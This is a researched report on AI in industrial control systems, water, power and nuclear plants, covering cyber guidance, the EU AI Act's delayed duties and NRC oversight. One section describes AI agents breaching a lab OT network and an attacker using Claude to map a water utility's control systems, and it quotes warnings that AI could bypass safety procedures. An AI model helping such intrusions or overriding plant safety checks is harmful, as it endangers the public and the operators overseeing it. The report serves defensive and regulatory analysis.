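Rob Demain, chief executive of the British security provider e2e-assure, is more pessimistic. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, he says that companies are far from being able to secure AI in IT, "let alone OT". He warns that AI recommendations could override manual checks and bypass safety procedures.

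The OT Cyber Coalition is more favourable to AI for one purpose, cyber defence, and wants AI-based defences used inside OT. Wider use of these defences would also enlarge the market for security vendors.

John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, calls the Coalition's advice excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He told The IT Nerd that many old systems are hard to replace, and that some cannot be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. The same objection applies to parts of the allied guidance. A waterworks whose old controllers share a network with its offices might need an expensive rebuild before it could let data flow only outward.

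### AI-assisted attacks

Attackers' use of AI gives owners reasons to be cautious and to hurry. The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated OT laboratory. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). An attack on a working plant with staff on watch might take longer or fail.

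A real attacker used AI in a similar way in January 2026, after breaking into the office systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) describes the case, based on Dragos's account. The attacker had Anthropic's Claude investigate the network. Claude identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing control equipment, then researched how to gain access.

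Unusual equipment used to have some protection because few attackers bothered to study it. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that an attacker can now do this work with an LLM in about three minutes for $3. This is a reason for caution, because any AI in the plant gives attackers another target, and AI that controls a setpoint gives them a way to affect the process. Wieczorek adds that defenders can now also afford to build protection for a system of which only 12 exist.

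The need for speed also makes it harder to insist on human approval. Respondents to the SANS survey detected only 41% of their incidents within 24 hours. If an attack can reach the controllers in 16 minutes, waiting for someone to approve a defensive action could be dangerous. This is probably the best argument for letting some AI act by itself in OT.

Such an action can be limited to cutting the link between the office and control networks, which leaves the chlorine sensor connected to the PLC. Blocking traffic inside the control network might disconnect the sensor. The water works would first have to test that it can run with the link cut.

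Basic security is at least as important when attacks come faster. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the security vendor Finite State, told Alspach that AI mainly increases the number and pace of ordinary attacks. Many of these attacks exploit weak passwords and devices exposed to the internet.

### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of the safeguards in the allied guidance will become legal duties. The AI Act of 2024 classes some AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists many of them, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

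The provider of a high-risk system, usually its vendor, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the design and build in automatic logging. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider must assess it against these requirements before sale and monitor it afterwards. A utility that uses the system must follow the instructions, keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Those people must be able to override or stop the system. The Act does not require them to approve every action, so it is more permissive about closed-loop use than the allied guidance.

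Many AI systems in a plant fall outside this class. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. Its preamble explains that AI has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not have one.

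This rule does not follow the distinction between advising and acting, as the water works shows:

| AI at the water works | Allied guidance (voluntary) | EU AI Act (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM decides when to cut off the chlorine | Almost certainly unsuitable | High-risk |
| Predictive model warns staff of dangerous chlorine levels | Acceptable if staff can check it and false alarms are rare | Probably high-risk |
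| AI moves the setpoint to save chemicals | Limit use without human approval | Possibly outside the class |
| AI alerts staff to intruders on the network | Acceptable | Outside the class |

The model that reduces chemical use can change the water directly, but its vendor could argue that it only optimises performance. A regulator might reply that the 2024 definition also covered components whose failure endangers people. A vendor can also claim that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, but the vendor must document that assessment and register the system.

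### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. National Law Review warns organisations against treating the change as a broad pause on AI regulation.

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that would help vendors comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise vendors. They said applying the rules anyway could have raised costs significantly.

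These reasons are particularly strong for control systems, because CISA and its partners found that international AI standards were designed mainly for IT. A vendor of chlorine controllers would have had to guess what compliance meant, and waterworks would probably have paid higher prices as a result.

The main argument against the delay is that vendors can sell safety-related AI to water and power companies for another 16 months without meeting these duties. Even after the deadline, a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly.

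OT equipment often lasts 15 years, so a controller first sold in November 2027 and installed unchanged in 2030 could still be exempt in 2045. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may cover some municipal water works. The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to fix a flawed design, because a significant change would end the exemption.

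Others criticise the delay because they think the Act's requirements are excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that lawmakers postponed the excessive requirements for high-risk systems without changing them. If so, vendors will face the same burden in December 2027, although they should have standards to work from by then.

A utility that buys AI before that date can still write the Act's main requirements into the contract, including documentation, automatic logs and a way to stop the system. The allied guidance already recommends similar terms.

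## What vendors, electric utilities and nuclear plants are doing

Most AI that power companies and other plant owners now buy helps staff write code, inspect equipment or search documents. AI that acts on the physical process is much rarer. A chemical plant adopted it in 2023, and researchers tested it on a small nuclear reactor in 2026. The table sorts the main examples by the uses described earlier for the chlorine loop.

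| System | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens's and Rockwell Automation's copilots | Writing PLC code offline | On sale |
| Yokogawa's AI controller for a distillation column | Driving equipment directly | Adopted for routine operation in 2023 |
| Drone-image analysis at the New York Power Authority | Advising staff | In use |
| NIVA, a document assistant for US nuclear plants | Advising staff | Available since August 2026 |
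| AI control of Purdue University's reactor | Driving equipment directly | Trial in 2026 |
| Microsoft and Department of Energy work on reactor control | Intended to act on the process | Research |

### Assistants for control engineers

Siemens, a German maker of PLCs, offers its Industrial Copilot inside the software that engineers use to program its controllers. An engineer at the water works might ask it for code that doubles the pump's output when the flow doubles and stops the pump if the flow meter fails. The LLM drafts the program in a PLC language, and the engineer reads it, runs it on a simulated controller, corrects it and downloads it to the real PLC. Rockwell Automation, a US rival, has a similar copilot in its FactoryTalk Design Studio software.

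The vendors argue that experienced control engineers are scarce and spend too much time on routine code. Having AI quickly draft that code could leave them more time for testing, unless their employers give them more programs to write instead.

Early tests showed that the drafts needed checking. In 2024 Fakih and colleagues built LLM4PLC, a system that runs an LLM's code through a compiler and a formal verifier and returns any errors to the model to fix. These checks raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%. Newer models would probably do better, as Liu and colleagues' sorting-station experiment suggests.

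A formal verifier checks whether any state a program can reach breaks a stated rule. It can prove that the chlorine pump never runs while the flow meter reports a fault, but only if someone has written that rule down. The engineer still has to work out what could go wrong at the plant, which is the part of the job that most depends on experience.

### AI control at a chemical plant

In early 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI controller run a distillation column in Japan for 35 consecutive days. The column separates liquids by their boiling points. The controller's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score for each outcome. They used a simulated plant, where early mistakes did no damage.

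The AI then operated valves on the real column. It had to keep the product up to standard and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not achieved this, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. After a field test of almost a year, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023. The companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

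This is good but narrow evidence that closed-loop AI can work in routine production. The model did one job on one column, and the companies that reported the saving had an interest in it. The comparison was with manual operation, so a process that PID control already handles well might gain much less. The result also does not carry over to LLMs, which nobody trains on a single column's behaviour. A waterworks could follow the same steps with a small model of its own, but it would need a simulator that includes storms and failed sensors.

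### Electric utilities

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, formed the Open Power AI Consortium in March 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Articul8. The consortium develops AI models trained on the industry's data. Individual utilities have adopted many separate tools, and regulators do not have a full list of them.

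New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 17 September 2026. It gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every use of AI in their operations and their policies for managing it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will judge those policies against accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include false outputs, cyberattacks, configuration errors and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

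The known uses of AI in New York are outside the control loop. Consolidated Edison uses it in customer service and to identify possible equipment problems. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data for managing vegetation, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. Errors can still do harm, for example if the software misses a tree that later falls on a line, but staff usually have days or weeks to notice them.

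The commission defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a single inventory will cover both a load forecast and software that operates a switch. The inventory will be much more useful if the commission also asks which systems can act without a person's approval. The answers could supply, for one state, some of the data that CSET asked the federal government to collect.

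An inventory also goes out of date when a vendor changes its product or an employee connects an approved tool to a new source of data. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) describes how these changes can happen without a change request. For example, the vendor may switch on a new feature in software that the utility approved two years ago, or update the model so that operators see different recommendations.

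Large North American utilities must follow the critical infrastructure protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). One of these, CIP-010, requires utilities to record a baseline configuration for covered systems and control changes to it. If an AI model runs on the vendor's servers, an update can change its advice without changing the utility's own software or baseline. Some AI tools fall outside the standards entirely. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber, which describes this gap, advises utilities on such matters, but the gap follows from how the software works.

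A utility can test for such changes by replaying recorded cases, as Vyas and colleagues recommend. If the old and new versions give the same advice in 300 representative cases, the utility can be about 95% confident that the update changes the advice in fewer than 1% of similar cases, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5%. This is weak evidence about rare emergencies, so the utility has to add those to the test set. The contract must also require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version running until the test is finished.

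### The nuclear regulator's levels of autonomy

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a scale that separates advice from action. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, sets out five provisional levels:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1, insight | Assists people in ways that do not affect plant safety or control |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
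| 3, operation | Decides and acts under human supervision |
| 4, fully autonomous | Decides and acts without human intervention or oversight |

Closed-loop use begins at level 3. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

The plan also distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automatic system follows rules that engineers set in advance. Reactor protection systems, for example, shut a reactor down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and nuclear plants have relied on them for decades. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. A reactor can therefore run with little human intervention without using AI.

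The NRC evaluates AI tools as part of the activities it already regulates and has no separate rules for AI. In October 2024 it published a review of its regulations and of more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The review concluded that the framework is generally sufficient for AI but that some areas may need clarification. As of November 2026, that is still the NRC's stated position.

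The review found possible gaps in 71 guides (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). Some guides describe checks that a person carries out and leave open whether AI could do them. Others explain how to keep the air in a control room safe to breathe. If a reactor ran with nobody in the control room, that guidance might need to focus on protecting equipment instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An NRC working group preferred writing new guidance for particular uses and ranked new regulations among the least desirable options. It acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

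A company may therefore propose AI for a safety-related function, but it would have to make the case with little AI-specific guidance to follow.

### A document assistant for the US fleet

Nuclear plants have so far adopted AI mainly to find information. In August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, available across the US fleet. It developed the tool with EPRI, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute. NIVA uses regulations, standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and it also searches records of past events at plants (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Early users in the six-month pilot of both functions included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

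NIVA's functions involve reading documents, and none of them sends commands to plant equipment, although the launch announcement contains no explicit ban on connecting NIVA to that equipment. A separate Atomic Canyon product, Neutron, works with a single plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

The assistant's answers include citations that staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Checking them can reveal that the assistant misreported a document, but is less likely to reveal that it overlooked a more relevant one, since the citations it does give will all be correct. An engineer who asks about a vibrating pump might get an accurate account of four past events but not learn of a fifth, in which the same vibration came before a failure.

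Most of NIVA's work belongs at level 1 of the NRC's scale. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. If that tool recommends how to deal with a fault in equipment that matters for safety, it will reach level 2.

Power companies want to get more from existing reactors, reopen closed ones and build new ones, but they are short of engineers. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the industry could not meet its goals without generative AI to help its workforce do more. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports a manager's estimate that staff at California's Diablo Canyon plant, which installed Neutron in 2024, spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for records. That is the working time of seven or eight people. The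 manager expected Neutron to reduce it greatly, but this was a forecast rather than a measured saving.

Nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations by October 2026, and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Integrating AI into operations does not necessarily mean letting it control reactors. Lauderdale told CalMatters that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now", The Markup reported in 2025. In 2026, he told IEEE Spectrum that he still expected people to make the operating decisions for a very long time, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

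### The Purdue reactor test

Researchers have gone further at PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports that a team adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho in real time. The system linked computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia and the reactor. It calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod to change the reactor's power and sent the instruction to Indiana, where nobody moved the rod by hand.

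The test had two stages. In the first, a digital control loop adjusted the power automatically, which is conventional automation. In the second, the team added a reinforcement-learning model that ran in a simulation of the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the same sequence. Only the second stage is evidence about AI, although headlines about a remotely controlled reactor are true of both.

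The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout and could overrule the remote commands, much like the chlorine cut-off at the water works. The AI also had a modest task, which was to hold the power steady and smooth out small fluctuations.

In its announcement, Idaho National Laboratory did not compare how closely the two stages held the power or report how long each one ran. The test therefore shows that the arrangement is feasible, but not that AI controls a reactor better than an ordinary loop. A commercial reactor would be a much harder case because its fuel keeps producing a great deal of heat after shutdown, and a needless shutdown takes a large amount of electricity off the grid.

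The main reason to continue is cost. Stylianos Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, suggests in Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* that staff in one distant control room could monitor several reactors. Sharing staff matters most for small reactors. If a 50-megawatt reactor needed the same crew as a 1,000-megawatt one, its staff would cost 20 times as much per unit of electricity. A crew that could monitor four small reactors would reduce that to five times as much.

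Remote control also needs a connection that can carry commands into the plant, and the allied cyber agencies would rather avoid such connections. Whether or not AI sends the commands, a remote operator would have to protect the connection and show that the reactor stays safe when the connection fails.

### Microsoft and the Department of Energy

The DOE considered AI-directed control in its 2024 risk assessment and now supports research on it. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports on a partnership that aims to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories. The Genesis Mission is the DOE's programme for using AI in science and energy. Microsoft's cloud hosted part of the Purdue test, but a laboratory research fund paid for the test. The partnership is a research commitment and has not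 put AI in control of any commercial reactor.

In December 2025 a DOE scientist told a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency that future plants might need human intervention in less than 5% of normal operations, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that the claims were "quite concerning" and showed a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop. She objected in particular to combining this with AI-written safety analyses.

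The 5% figure is hard to judge without knowing what would handle the other 95%. Conventional automation could do much of that work with rules that engineers can inspect. Khlaaf's point about safety analysis is stronger. If similar models write the safety case and run the plant, they may miss the same hazard, and the people who would once have caught it may no longer be doing either job.

### Why regulators want proof first

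*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), which the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published together, explains the regulators' reasons most fully. It sets out non-binding principles and sorts AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. Even AI that helps to design a safety system may be manageable if a person can check the output before anyone uses it. If there is no time to check, either the AI must work properly or something more robust must contain its mistakes.

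The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can identify more of the ways it might fail. They also warn that the same AI could fail in the same way at several reactors at once. They consider failure in some functions so serious that AI would be very hard to justify there at present. They do not object to AI in general. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box, for instance, may spare workers radiation exposure at little risk.

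Advisory AI can cause trouble too. In one example, AI analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems. Each recommendation might look reasonable to the person who approves it, but the harm appears only in the number of trips over several years.

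*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock review of software that diagnoses faults in a system for purifying liquid sodium, a reactor coolant. The software compares sensor readings with a physical model and ranks the likely faults. Reviewers asked how its accuracy varied with each input, what happened when a faulty sensor was removed, and how staff would know when to recalibrate it. The team concluded that the accuracy a reviewer demands should depend on how errors affect the safety of the whole system, so reviewers need not always require proof that the AI never fails.

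Suppose, for example, that a fault occurs once in ten years and the plant can tolerate one undetected fault in 1,000 years. If the AI is the only detector, it can miss at most 1% of faults. If an independent alarm catches 95% of the faults the AI misses, the AI can miss up to 20%, since 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 is 0.001 undetected faults a year. This calculation is wrong if the AI and the alarm depend on the same sensor, so a reviewer would have to check the wiring as well as the model.

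The NRC is working on a similar approach for software that monitors the condition of equipment. NRC (2026) slides propose basing the level of scrutiny on the component's importance to safety, the software's function, the effect of a failure and how well proven the technology is. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project saw considerable value in AI for real-time monitoring, but concluded that explainability alone was not enough where the safety consequences were higher, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

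Companies complain, with some reason, that they cannot gather evidence about uses of AI they are not allowed to try. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop* (2024) reports that they asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which industry and regulator could examine safety-related AI together. Research reactors such as PUR-1 could serve this purpose, and so could running an AI alongside a commercial plant's controls without letting it act.

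Either approach needs a regulator with enough experts to examine the results. In a Fierce Network opinion piece, Stephen Saunders notes that the Trump administration proposed to cut the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminate nearly 200 posts, on the grounds that the agency was too averse to risk. Saunders believes the cuts are meant to weaken the NRC's ability to refuse. Whatever the motive, an NRC with fewer reviewers would probably either approve AI more slowly or check it less thoroughly.
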